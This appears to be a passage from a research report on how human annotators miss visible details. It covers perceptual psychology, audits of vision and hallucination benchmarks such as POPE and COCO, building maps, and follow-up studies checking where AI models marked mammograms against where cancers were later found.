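A higher miss rate can mean that observers have become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or only that they have become less willing to say "present". Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of images with a target on which the observer reports one, F the share of images without a target on which the observer reports one anyway, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Then

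d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

where d′ measures how well the observer discriminates, and a higher c means more reluctance to say "present". In the mammography experiment, radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. With the miss rates above, this gives a c of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, and a d′ of 1.8 and 1.4. The radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer in the clinic. They may also have discriminated less well there, although with only 50 cancers that difference could be due to chance.

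Greater reluctance acts like a stricter guideline, so a developer can offset it in training by changing the penalty for rejected claims, but no penalty can make up for poorer discrimination.

Most of the evidence suggests that observers miss rare targets because they are reluctant to report them. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity shifted the criterion (c) towards "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, with no reliable change in sensitivity (d′). They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which rare lesions were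 no more likely to be missed, even by novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Feedback makes the effect larger. In the pooled data, the shift was significantly greater when the experimenter told observers after every image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues also describe an experiment on spotting road hazards in which the effect appeared only with feedback. Annotators rarely learn whether each judgement was correct, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them. But radiologists reading screening mammograms still missed 30% of the inserted cancers, even though they don't get immediate feedback on each case.

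The miss rate can be much higher for extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening phone game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Many details that a vision-language model might mention are at least this rare in a photograph collection.

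Some of these misses are easy to prevent. Observers answer faster when targets are rare, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that many of their misses are hasty responses that they correct if allowed to change their answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets on 10% or 50% of trials and traced most misses of rare targets to moments when attention had drifted from the task. An undo button might help with hasty answers, and shorter sessions might help with wandering attention. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn, and notes that airport screeners and drivers show it too.

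The effect on annotators depends on what they are looking for. Someone who labels people behind glass in photographs is looking for a rare object and will tend to leave it out of the answer key. Someone who checks an accurate model's statements is looking for rare hallucinations and may start to miss them. Rarity might also have the opposite effect, because in experiments where people sort items one at a time without feedback, they tend to widen a category as its members become rare. Researchers call this prevalence-induced concept change. Annotators who rarely see a clear hallucination might then start to mark doubtful but true statements as hallucinations.

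### One find can hide the next

An image often contains several things worth reporting, and finding one makes people more likely to miss another. Radiologists noticed this in the 1960s and named it satisfaction of search, on the theory that a reader who has found one abnormality feels satisfied and stops looking. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, report that these misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological error.

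Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, tested whether people are more likely to miss a faint target when an obvious one is also present. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles. Each scene had three versions, with an obvious face, a faint face or both, so the faint face was identical whether or not the obvious one was there. Participants had about 30 seconds per image and clicked on every face they found. Sixty people recruited online found the faint face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when the obvious one was also there. Among 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%.

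The online participants also stopped searching sooner when they had found the obvious face. If they then missed the faint one, they had searched for 12.8 seconds on average, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a faint face that was alone in the scene. People who stopped sooner after a first find tended to show a larger effect, though the correlation was modest (−0.32).

Early stopping is probably not the whole explanation. In the first direct test, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, but still missed more abnormalities. Adamo and colleagues discuss two other explanations. Finding one target may prime people to notice similar ones, and in simulated baggage searches people missed fewer second targets when the two were alike. Or the first target may take up attention and memory, which would explain why people miss fewer second targets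 when the first disappears once found.

If any of the three explanations is right, annotators who label a photograph may record the shopkeeper at the counter and miss the woman behind the window. An annotator who has found one invented object in a long description may also read the rest less carefully and miss another, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Objects that nobody asked about

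People can also miss something large and obvious if they are concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known medical demonstration, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small growths. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla, nor did any of 25 people without medical training. Eye tracking showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

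*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this study and later ones. In an online survey of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees, only 34 mentioned a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray. More than 34 probably saw it, because the survey only asked for comments on the case. In another experiment, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The final scan also showed two findings that mattered to the patient, a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes.

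Hults and colleagues point out that many such studies do not strictly test inattentional blindness. Once people have noticed one odd thing, they start looking for others, so only the first unexpected object is a valid test, and several studies did not report results for it separately. The distinction matters because people who do well on attention tests also tend to do well at searching for expected targets, but their scores barely predict whether they will notice an unexpected object. A project therefore could not solve inattentional blindness by hiring annotators with better test scores.

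Telling people what to look for may prevent many of these misses. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, or 35%. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found no lesions in an average of 4.5 patients, or 7.5%. A model's claim can also tell people what to look for. If a model's description of a scan mentions a gorilla, a radiologist who overlooked the gorilla would probably see it at once. An annotator's failure to list an object is therefore weaker evidence that the object is absent than the same annotator's failure to find it when asked. But every patient in the study had lesions, so the result does not show how often the same instruction would lead radiologists to report lesions that were not there.

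### Large cancers that people missed

Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, found a pattern in mammograms that differs from the CAMELYON16 results, which might suggest that models have an advantage only with tiny details. From 1,829 examinations with known outcomes, they selected 26 cancers on which a commercial AI system and human readers had disagreed. The AI had missed 15 and people had missed 11.

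The cancers that people missed had a median size of 21 mm, compared with 9 mm for those the AI missed. Fourteen radiologists then examined all 26 cancers without knowing whether people or the AI had missed each one. They described the lesion as very visible in 26% of readings of the cancers people had missed and 17% of readings of those the AI had missed. They saw no lesion in 16% of readings of the first group and 29% of the second.

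van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people had often overlooked these larger cancers, and that the AI had usually given the small ones a suspicion score below its threshold. They also suggest that radiologists may have seen suspicious calcium deposits and judged them harmless. These are different errors. Pointing to the spot would help a radiologist who had overlooked it, but not one who had seen it and misjudged it. The study can't tell how common each error was.

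The sample is also small and uneven. A cancer counted as missed by people if even one of several readers missed it, so others may have found it. Ten of the 11 cancers came from a single centre in Padua, and one radiologist measured all the sizes. The 14 radiologists agreed poorly about what they saw, especially about how likely the cancers missed by people were to be malignant. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that a reviewer can safely reject a model's claim on the grounds that nobody could have missed something so large.

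### Repeated misses

A second look helps only if misses are at least partly random. When observers searched for a letter T among Ls, most of their errors were random, so the same person would often find the target on another attempt. But *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports that some misses recur. On one type of display, observers missed a target on both presentations 17.8% of the time, and they missed the same target both times almost twice as often as expected by chance (12.8% compared with 6.8%). On another type, they missed a target on both presentations 4.8% of the time, about as often as expected if misses were random. The recurring misses resemble the systematic ones that extra labels cannot correct.

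### Crowd workers and paid annotation

Few of these observers were annotators. The most similar to annotators were the 60 online participants in the forest experiment, who earned $8 for about 40 minutes of searching and missed 42% of the faint faces even when nothing else in the scene distracted them. But the experimenters chose how faint to make the faces, so that figure does not estimate how often annotators miss details in ordinary photographs.

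Crowd workers have had mixed results on medical images. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, anonymous online workers, some of whom had completed a short training exercise, made 5,389 judgements of 84 photographs of the retina. They correctly identified 87% of the abnormal images but only 71% of the normal ones. They were therefore more likely to report disease in a normal image than to miss it in an abnormal one, the reverse of the CAMELYON16 panel's pattern. People without training may accept details that a model has invented more readily than specialists do.

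Crowds may still be weaker on subtle details. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, a crowd did about as well as individual experts overall but did worse at classifying discrete B-lines, a type of bright streak. More than half of the clips contained no B-lines, which may have hidden this weakness in the overall score. Both studies also used experts' labels as the reference standard, so they can't reveal anything that the experts missed too.

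The experiments show that trained people miss visible things, and they identify several causes. They don't provide a miss rate that a developer could use in the formulas for an annotation project. An annotator may have more time than the CAMELYON16 panel or much less, and may search for things that are common or extremely rare. An annotator's mistake has minor consequences compared with a missed cancer, although the radiologists in the mammography experiment missed more when they believed the patients were real.

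An annotation project can instead measure its own rate. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert cases with known answers into radiologists' normal work. A project could likewise insert photographs in which it has placed small or faint objects, and mix true claims about those objects with false claims about places where there is nothing. This would measure both m and s at the annotators' usual pay and pace.

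## Audits of labelled images and hallucination benchmarks

Most datasets contain no planted objects, so researchers estimate their errors by having people label the images again. Earlier efforts to improve labels often dealt with datasets that assign each photograph to a category, and not all of them relied on people. One from 2021, cited in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), used software to give photographs in ImageNet, long the standard test for image classifiers, several labels each instead of one. Newer audits are more relevant to what annotators overlook because they check whether particular objects are in the picture.

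### The labels behind POPE

POPE is a standard hallucination test made up of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Its usual version has 500 photographs from COCO (also called MSCOCO), whose annotators looked for 80 kinds of object in every image. Each photograph has six questions. Three name objects in COCO's labels, so the expected answer is "yes". The other three name objects that are not in the labels, and the expected answer is "no" because POPE's scoring treats any unlabelled object as absent.

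The test has three versions, or splits, with the same photographs and the same 1,500 "yes" questions. Each split also has 1,500 "no" questions about objects absent from the photographs. In the random split, these objects are chosen at random. In the popular split, they are the most common objects in the collection. In the adversarial split, they are objects that often appear alongside the ones in the photograph, such as a knife beside a fork.

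Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question.

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (same questions in every split) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random split | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular split | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial split | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", all splits | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "no" labels mostly involve objects that are hard to notice. Besides the people behind glass, the annotators missed chairs partly hidden by a tennis player and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Most of the wrong "yes" labels involve look-alikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The ambiguous cases often depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

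Most of the 80 kinds of object are absent from any given photograph, so even a careless annotator would leave mostly correct "no" labels. The low error rate for these labels therefore doesn't mean that annotators rarely missed objects.

Neuhaus and Hein then corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 versions of vision-language models. On the random split, false positives, meaning "yes" answers where the right answer is "no", nearly doubled for most models. They fell only on the adversarial split, and only slightly. If missed objects were the main problem, correcting the labels should have reduced false positives.

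The increase came from the wrong "yes" labels. A model that took the scooter for a motorcycle originally got credit because the annotator had made the same mistake. Under the corrected labels, that answer is a hallucination. These corrections added false positives on every split, but almost nothing offset them on the random split, because only about five of its 1,500 "no" labels were wrong. On the adversarial split, 33 were wrong and about 110 were ambiguous, and the models had said "yes" to many of those.

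The models did not repeat all of the annotators' mistakes. The published counts imply that InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" for 51 to 75 of the roughly 140 objects the annotators wrongly recorded, while InternVL2.5-78B answered "yes" for 21 to 33. This difference helps explain why the rankings changed. POPE ranks models by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The table gives averages over the three splits.

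| Model | F1 rank, before and after | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1st, 10th | 90.1%, 91.3% | 87.1%, 84.8% | 93.5%, 99.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3rd, 1st | 89.9%, 94.2% | 93.9%, 93.1% | 86.3%, 95.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12th, 2nd | 88.7%, 94.1% | 95.2%, 94.9% | 83.1%, 93.4% |

InternVL2.5-78B had lost points under the original labels for not reporting absent objects. A developer who chose a model by its POPE score would have picked InternVL2.5-26B, which answers "yes" more readily.

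Some of the supposed hallucinations were correct. On the adversarial split, InternVL2.5-78B had 112 false alarms, and 18 to 23 of them (16 to 21%) were about objects that the two relabellers found in the picture. For InternVL2.5-26B, it was 24 to 29 of 361 false alarms (7 to 8%). Both models were scored against the same 33 wrong "no" labels, but those labels account for a larger share of the false alarms of the model that made fewer mistakes, as expected from the earlier calculations.

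Errors in POPE can also affect systems trained on it. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict from a vision-language model's internal activity whether it was about to hallucinate. A language model produced the training labels by comparing each answer with the benchmark's answer key, without seeing the image. POPE supplied 1,230 of the 10,000 questions. Where POPE's key is wrong, the networks can learn to flag a true answer or pass a false one.

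*DASH* (2025) offers a harder replacement for POPE, built from images in which several models had reported an object that was apparently absent. Two people checked that the object was absent. Choosing images this way makes the checkers' misses matter more, because an object that several models report is more likely to be there. The images that do contain the object must show it clearly, so the test doesn't reward a model for finding a faint one.

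### Objects missing from COCO and street scenes

POPE covers only the objects that its questions name. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled every visible object of the listed kinds in COCO's 5,000 validation photographs and in three other collections, two of which, KITTI and Cityscapes, show street scenes. They told crowd workers to mark anything that might belong to a category, even if it was partly hidden. Over three rounds, workers saw the earlier marks and added any that were missing. Other workers drew a box around each object, and at least 11 people then chose its category or answered "can't solve".

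Three experts then reviewed a sample of 500 or 600 images from each collection and counted the objects missing from the old and new labels.

| Collection | Change in number of labelled objects | Missing from original labels | Missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

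For COCO, the 13.1% missing share is probably a better measure of what the annotators overlooked than the 40% increase. Cutting that share to 6.1% would increase the number of labelled objects by only about 8%. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from groups of objects, which COCO's annotators could label as one item but the new workers labelled object by object. KITTI's figure is also inflated, because its original rules let annotators mark whole regions as "don't care", and the experts counted every object inside them.

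COCO's original labels lacked 16,219 objects in the new set, but most of these were small or doubtful. Only 2,685 were at least 40 pixels high and had a category probability of at least 80% in the workers' votes. Wrong categories were rare, with 254 cases.

Penquitt and colleagues also tested whether a model's false alarms could lead reviewers to such errors. They used Grounding DINO, which finds objects named in text, and collected the detections that were counted as wrong under COCO's original labels. Only 2.1% of these pointed to a real label error. When they kept only detections above the confidence cut-off that best balanced precision and recall, the share rose to 38% on COCO and 57% on KITTI. Some of the label errors were badly drawn boxes rather than missing objects. Even so, a reviewer who dismissed every confident false alarm on COCO would be wrong about 38% of them, and one who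 accepted them all as label errors would be wrong about 62%.

The KITTI results also fit the prediction that models learn to omit what their training labels omit. Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which rewards finding many objects with few false alarms. Under the new labels, Grounding DINO, which can search for categories it was not specially trained on, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 because some of its false alarms became correct detections. RT-DETR-L, which was fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. The two detectors also differ in design, so these results don't isolate the effect of the training labels.

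Unlike the corrections to POPE, the new labels left the ranking of detectors largely unchanged. One likely reason is that the detectors' scores on COCO ranged from 29 to 57, whereas the POPE models' F1 scores were between 85.7% and 90.1%, close enough that much smaller changes could reorder them.

### Instructions for details that annotators cannot confirm

Penquitt and colleagues asked workers to mark doubtful objects and kept the vote split as a probability. Creators of hallucination datasets have handled doubt in quite different ways.

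*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) collects about 104,000 sentences paired with images, most from descriptions written by vision-language models. Annotators labelled each sentence "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown". They used "unknown" for objects too small to recognise and for things an image cannot show, such as a smell. The evaluation excludes these sentences, so a model is not penalised for a faint detail that annotators could not judge, but the benchmark also can't measure how often models invent such details.

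The annotators of VisionHall, a dataset introduced in *ZINA*, had no option for marking doubtful cases. Their instructions define six kinds of hallucination and tell them to click on the wrong words, so each annotator had to decide how to handle doubt. Li and colleagues gave annotators the image along with existing captions and object locations, and asked them to mark anything that conflicted with this material. If the existing labels omit a woman behind glass, an annotator has a reason to reject a sentence about her before looking for her.

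| Dataset or project | What annotators do with a detail they cannot confirm | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected POPE labels (Neuhaus and Hein) | Mark the question "ambiguous", and the question is dropped | Removes doubtful cases from the score |
| HalDec-Bench (Saito and colleagues) | Mark the sentence "unknown", and the sentence is dropped | Removes doubtful cases from the score |
| SHEEP (Mickus and colleagues) | Mark a factual claim as a hallucination | Penalises true claims about faint details |
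| VisionHall (*ZINA*) | Decide for themselves | Varies between annotators |
| Conversations about images (Li and colleagues) | Check the image with existing captions and object locations at hand | May repeat omissions in the older labels |
| Relabelled COCO (Penquitt and colleagues) | Mark the object, then vote on its category | Records the doubt as a probability |

A model's hallucination rate on these datasets therefore depends partly on the instructions.

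Annotators also agree more when errors are easier to check. Two annotators disagreed over whether an answer contained any hallucination on about 30% of randomly chosen model answers in SHEEP, and on about 21% of answers into which people had deliberately written mistakes. Mickus and colleagues had told the writers to make mistakes that could be discovered from the image, but a model's mistakes may not be discoverable that way.

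Saito and colleagues checked their labels more thoroughly than most. They tested five annotators on 100 images, kept the reliable ones and inspected each later batch of about 200 images. They also reviewed every sentence that one trusted annotator or any two annotators marked incorrect. This helps protect true statements when one annotator misses a detail, but it does less to catch an invented detail that every annotator accepted, because no "incorrect" vote would trigger the review.

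In a final check, the researchers examined 539 sentences from 100 images and judged 97% of the labels correct. The same researchers had settled the doubtful labels earlier, so they would tend to overlook the same details again. The remaining 3% matters more for accurate models such as GPT-5, for which HalDec-Bench records hallucinations in only 6.5% of sentences. If 3% of the labels on GPT-5's sentences were wrong, and every error was a true sentence marked "incorrect", nearly half of its recorded hallucinations would be true sentences. The extra review makes this worst case unlikely.

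Models used as hallucination detectors did little better than chance on descriptions by Gemini-3-Pro, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.62. On descriptions by ShareGPT, a much weaker model, the best detector reached 0.85. Saito and colleagues attribute the general pattern to stronger models making subtler errors. Label errors might also contribute to the low scores on Gemini-3-Pro's descriptions, since wrong labels would lower the detectors' AUCs.

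### Text, tables and charts in documents

Documents are easier to audit than photographs, because an auditor can often settle a dispute by quoting the page. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) audited a test of 1,082 questions about 135 long documents. Many of the questions depend on tables, charts or figures. Zhang started with questions where a capable system's confident answer disagreed with the answer key.

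The audit led to 106 corrections, nearly all accompanied by a quotation from the page or the arithmetic that supports the change. In 26 cases, the recorded answer was wrong. Some annotators had copied a value from a neighbouring table row, and others had confused a chart's gridlines with its printed labels. In another 14 cases, the answer key listed the question as having no answer in the document, although it had one. In only two cases did the key give an answer when the document contained none.

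These corrections affect about 10% of the questions, but that isn't an estimate of how often annotators misread documents, because some corrections concern badly worded questions and ten concern a document that was missing from the collection. Zhang looked where errors were most likely, and left about 95 disputed counting and listing questions unchanged because the key could not be proved wrong. Zhang points out that such errors lower the scores of strong systems most, and don't affect a weak system's score because it gets those questions wrong anyway.

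An answer key can also be incomplete. *AtomCite* (2026) describes two document tests that list only one page of evidence for each question, although the same fact may appear on several pages. A scan found 505 additional pages of evidence across 2,058 questions. A model that cited one of those pages would be marked wrong under the original keys.

Matching text automatically can cause the opposite error. In *BoundingDocs* (2025), the answer to a question sometimes has several marked locations on the page because the same text appears more than once. In a small sample checked by hand, about 38% of such questions had at least one marked location that was unrelated to the question. A model could therefore receive credit for pointing to the wrong "2019" on a form.

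Zhang's starting point favoured suspicious cases, a bias that auditing a whole collection avoids. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven student volunteers spent about two years inspecting all 400,000 scanned documents in a widely used collection. They marked whether each document fitted its assigned category or chose "unsure", and the audit reports unresolved cases separately. However, each batch of 1,000 documents came from a single category, and the volunteers knew which one, so they were looking for exceptions in a long run of similar pages. If errors were rare, the volunteers may have missed a larger share of them, as observers in search experiments do when targets are rare.

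Text in photographs, such as on shop signs and number plates, is harder to audit because there may be no clearer copy to check against. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in VQA v2.0, a large set of questions about photographs, but none of these audits measures how often annotators overlook or misread small text.

### Buildings in satellite and aerial images

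Labels for satellite and aerial images often come from maps or surveys, so an object may be unlabelled even though no annotator overlooked it. *Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery with Noisy and Sparse Geo-Annotations* (2022) lists GPS errors, uneven ground, changing camera angles and the time between the survey and the photograph as causes of label errors. A house built after the survey but before the photograph would be visible in the image but missing from the map.

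Maps can also omit real objects because of rules about what to include. Poland's BDOT10k database leaves out most buildings of 40 square metres or less. To test a building detector more fairly, *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) supplemented the official labels with greenhouses, parking shelters and other structures found in aerial photographs and in other layers of the map. Without these additions, a correctly detected greenhouse would have counted as a false alarm.

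The problem is worst for small buildings. *A comparative assessment of global building and settlement datasets* (2026) checked three worldwide building maps against reference data. Of the mapped buildings measuring 20 to 40 square metres, 71% to 81% had no match and counted as false positives. Some of these buildings may have been real, since the reference data may be incomplete in a few areas, according to the assessment.

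GlobalBuildingAtlas had the highest share, 81%. According to *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025), that map contains 2.75 billion buildings, compared with 1.7 billion in 3D-GloBFP, another of the three. A map could have many small unmatched buildings because it includes more real sheds or because it includes more that don't exist. Telling which would require a sharper image, a more complete reference or a site visit.

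Sharper images have settled some cases. For *GeoAI-based post-segmentation quality validation of building footprints via spatial feature engineering* (2026), people checked 4,162 software-drawn building outlines against aerial photographs at 15 centimetres per pixel and judged 1,137 (27%) erroneous. These errors include badly drawn outlines of real buildings. The check covered only outlines the software had drawn, so it couldn't reveal buildings the software had missed.

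The same caution applies to *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (2024), a collection of drone images of disaster areas. A committee corrected the labels of 1,285 buildings (5.9%) and added 108 buildings (0.5%). The 0.5% does not measure how many buildings the annotators missed, because the committee added buildings at its own discretion, mainly of types it thought were underrepresented.

Some gaps are deliberate. *A Bayesian Approach for Earthquake Impact Modelling* (2024) compared satellite-based damage records with a separate map of buildings and found about 65,000 buildings missing from the records. The records contained no undamaged buildings, which suggests that whoever compiled them had left those out. Treating every missing building as undamaged would still be risky, because cloud may have hidden some of them. A blank in such a record can mean that there was no building, that the building was undamaged,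 or that the view was obscured.

### What a second look can find

An audit can badly underestimate misses if they are systematic. Suppose a collection contains 900 people in the open, each of whom any annotator finds with probability 0.95, and 100 people behind glass, each of whom any annotator finds with probability 0.1. The original annotator lists about 865 of the 1,000. An auditor with the same abilities then finds about 43 of the 45 missing people in the open but only 9 of the 90 behind glass. The miss rate estimated from the audit would be about 6%, but the true rate is 13.5%. Nearly all of the people still missing would be behind glass.

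Auditors can do better if their task differs from the original one. The two people who relabelled POPE answered questions about named objects and found people behind glass whom COCO's annotators had missed. Penquitt and colleagues used repeated searches, but their experts still found 6.1% of COCO's objects missing from the new labels. The true share may be higher because only one expert reviewed each image.

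Suggestions from a model or an earlier worker can draw attention to overlooked details, but they also influence the answer. Penquitt and colleagues measured this influence by having people categorise the same objects with and without a proposed category. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposal raised the share of votes for that category by 16.8 percentage points on average, and a statistical correction reduced the increase to 7.2 points. Proposals had no such effect in KITTI. Reviewers who see a model's claims during an audit can therefore find more missing objects but also approve more invented ones.

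Evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewer's eyes avoids both problems. In Zhang's audit, human reviewers agreed in two rounds that nothing in the document fitted one question, but an automatic check then found an item that did. The antibody stain in CAMELYON16 similarly revealed tumour deposits that pathologists had overlooked on the ordinary slides.

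## Follow-up studies of medical scans that people had read as normal

In medicine, what later happens to the patient can also provide evidence that does not depend on what reviewers see in the image. Suppose a model marks a spot on a scan that radiologists read as normal, and two years later a biopsy finds cancer at that spot. The mark was probably right, even if radiologists who reread the first scan would still see no tumour and dismiss the mark as a false alarm.

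Follow-up is also an imperfect check on a model's marks. A patient's tumour may never be diagnosed, so some true marks stay on record as false alarms. A tumour that is diagnosed may have formed only after the first scan. A breast tumour that measures 12 mm at diagnosis and doubles in volume every 200 days would have been about 5 mm across two years earlier and 2 mm across four years earlier. If it doubled every 100 days, it would have been about 2 mm across two years earlier and less than half a millimetre across four years earlier, leaving very little for a model to detect.

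Researchers can partly check for this by comparing where the model marked the scan with where the tumour was later found. A mark in the right place is much stronger evidence than a high score for the whole scan.

### Breast cancers marked four years early

Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues made this comparison in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (2026), using 129,385 screening examinations from one Norwegian hospital. Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years, and two radiologists independently read each one. The researchers ran two AI models on the stored images. Model A was a commercial product. Model B came from the Norwegian Computing Center and had not been trained on mammograms from the hospital's county. Both models give each examination a risk score and mark suspicious regions. An examination counted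 as high-risk if its score was in the top 10% for that model.

Screening had found cancer in 281 women who also had mammograms from two and four years before. Model A rated both earlier examinations high-risk for 43 of these women, and model B did so for 47. Twenty-nine women were in both groups, so the study covered 61 cancers. Two radiologists then checked whether the marks fell on the site of the cancer, which they knew from later images.

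| Time of mammogram | Model A: mark at the cancer site | Model B: mark at the cancer site |
|---|---|---|
| Four years before diagnosis | 26 of 43 (61%) | 27 of 47 (57%) |
| Two years before diagnosis | 35 of 43 (81%) | 35 of 47 (75%) |
| At diagnosis | 42 of 43 (98%) | 44 of 47 (94%) |

These figures count a correct mark in either of the two views of the breast. They are unlikely to be due to chance alone, because a tumour 12 mm across covers only about one square centimetre of the image. But a few matches could be coincidences, because a mammogram can have several marks, and tumours and marks may both be more common in some parts of the breast than in others. Correct marks in both views are harder to get by luck, and four years before diagnosis, model A had them in 18 cases and model B in 16.

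The radiologists also judged what a person could have seen at the cancer site on the older mammograms, using four categories from European screening guidelines.

| What the radiologists found at correctly marked sites, four years before diagnosis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 13 | 15 |
| A non-specific sign, unlikely to get the woman called back | 10 | 9 |
| A subtle sign that might have justified calling her back | 2 | 2 |
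| An obvious sign that the original readers missed | 1 | 1 |

For both models, the radiologists put 89% of the correctly marked sites in the first two categories, even though they knew where the cancer would appear, which should have made faint signs easier to see. As annotators checking the models' claims, they would have rejected most of these marks, even with unlimited time and an arrow pointing to the spot.

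Fewer than 89% of these cancers were invisible, because the categories mix what a radiologist can see with what a radiologist would act on. The radiologists saw no feature at 10 of the 26 sites that model A marked correctly and 13 of the 27 that model B marked correctly, but they saw something at the rest. Across all 61 cancers, 17 sites had a visible feature four years before diagnosis, and at 12 of those it was only calcifications, small calcium deposits that are usually harmless. The original readers may have seen these deposits and judged them benign, as van Winkel and colleagues suggested for some of the larger missed cancers.

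The review was not blinded, so the marks may have influenced what the radiologists reported. Whenever a model had marked the wrong place, the radiologists saw nothing at the cancer site, either because nothing was visible there or because no mark drew their attention to it. Both radiologists also belonged to the study team, which Martiniussen and colleagues acknowledge might have influenced the classifications.

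### How many cancers, and how many false alarms

The 61% for model A applies only to women whose examinations it had rated high-risk twice. Of all 281 cancers, model A flagged and correctly located 26 (about 9%) four years ahead, and model B did so for 27 (about 10%). Sites where the radiologists saw no feature made up only 4% to 5% of the 281. The models may have done somewhat better than this, because the study left out women whose mammograms scored high four years ahead but not two years ahead.

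These figures don't show how often a high score was wrong, because every woman in the sample developed cancer. Among all examinations in the top 10%, about 93% did not show cancer, according to Martiniussen and colleagues. That is roughly 12,000 of the 12,900 examinations that each model rated high-risk. A radiologist who rejected every high-risk rating would be right about 93% of the time. Labels made that way would look accurate in an audit but would train a model to stop marking the early cancers that follow-up later confirmed.

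The sample also lacks a comparison with healthy women. Model A gave two high scores in a row to 15% of the women who developed cancer, and model B to 17%. Among all women, the share would be about 1% if a woman's scores were unrelated from one round to the next, and about 10% if the same women always scored high. The real figure is in between, since the same breast tends to look similar two years later. The scores therefore carry some information about later cancer, but the women who developed it could be anywhere from less than twice to more than ten times as likely as healthy women to have two high scores in a row.

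### A high score with the mark in the wrong place

On scans taken four years before diagnosis, model A marked the wrong place in 17 of its 43 cases and model B in 20 of its 47. A study that looked only at scores would have counted these errors as early detections. Most studies of this kind don't check where the marks are. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven evaluations of AI on screening mammograms, covering 447,676 examinations in total, and only one reported on the location of false marks.

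There are several ways a model could give a high score and mark the wrong place on the mammogram of a woman who later developed cancer. It may have reacted to a harmless lump when the cancer happened to develop elsewhere, or to a type of breast tissue in which cancer is more common, with no tumour there yet. In either case the mark is false as a perceptual claim, because there was no cancer at the place it indicated. The later diagnosis makes the alarm look right for a reason unrelated to what the model marked. A vision-language model that wrote "this mammogram shows a tumour" without giving a location would get credit for all 43 cases, including those 17.

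### Cancers that appear between screenings

Radiologists found the 281 cancers on mammograms at a later screening. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a normal screening result and before the next appointment, often because the woman has noticed symptoms. Interval cancers are a harder test, partly because many grow fast and may have been absent or tiny at the time of screening.

Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, reviewed 270 Norwegian cancers with a different commercial system, Transpara, which scores examinations from 1 to 10. Four radiologists looked at 126 cancers found at screening with a score of 10, and the system had marked every one in the right place. They also looked at 120 interval cancers with a score of 10 on the preceding mammogram, and the system was right in 93 cases and wrong in 27.

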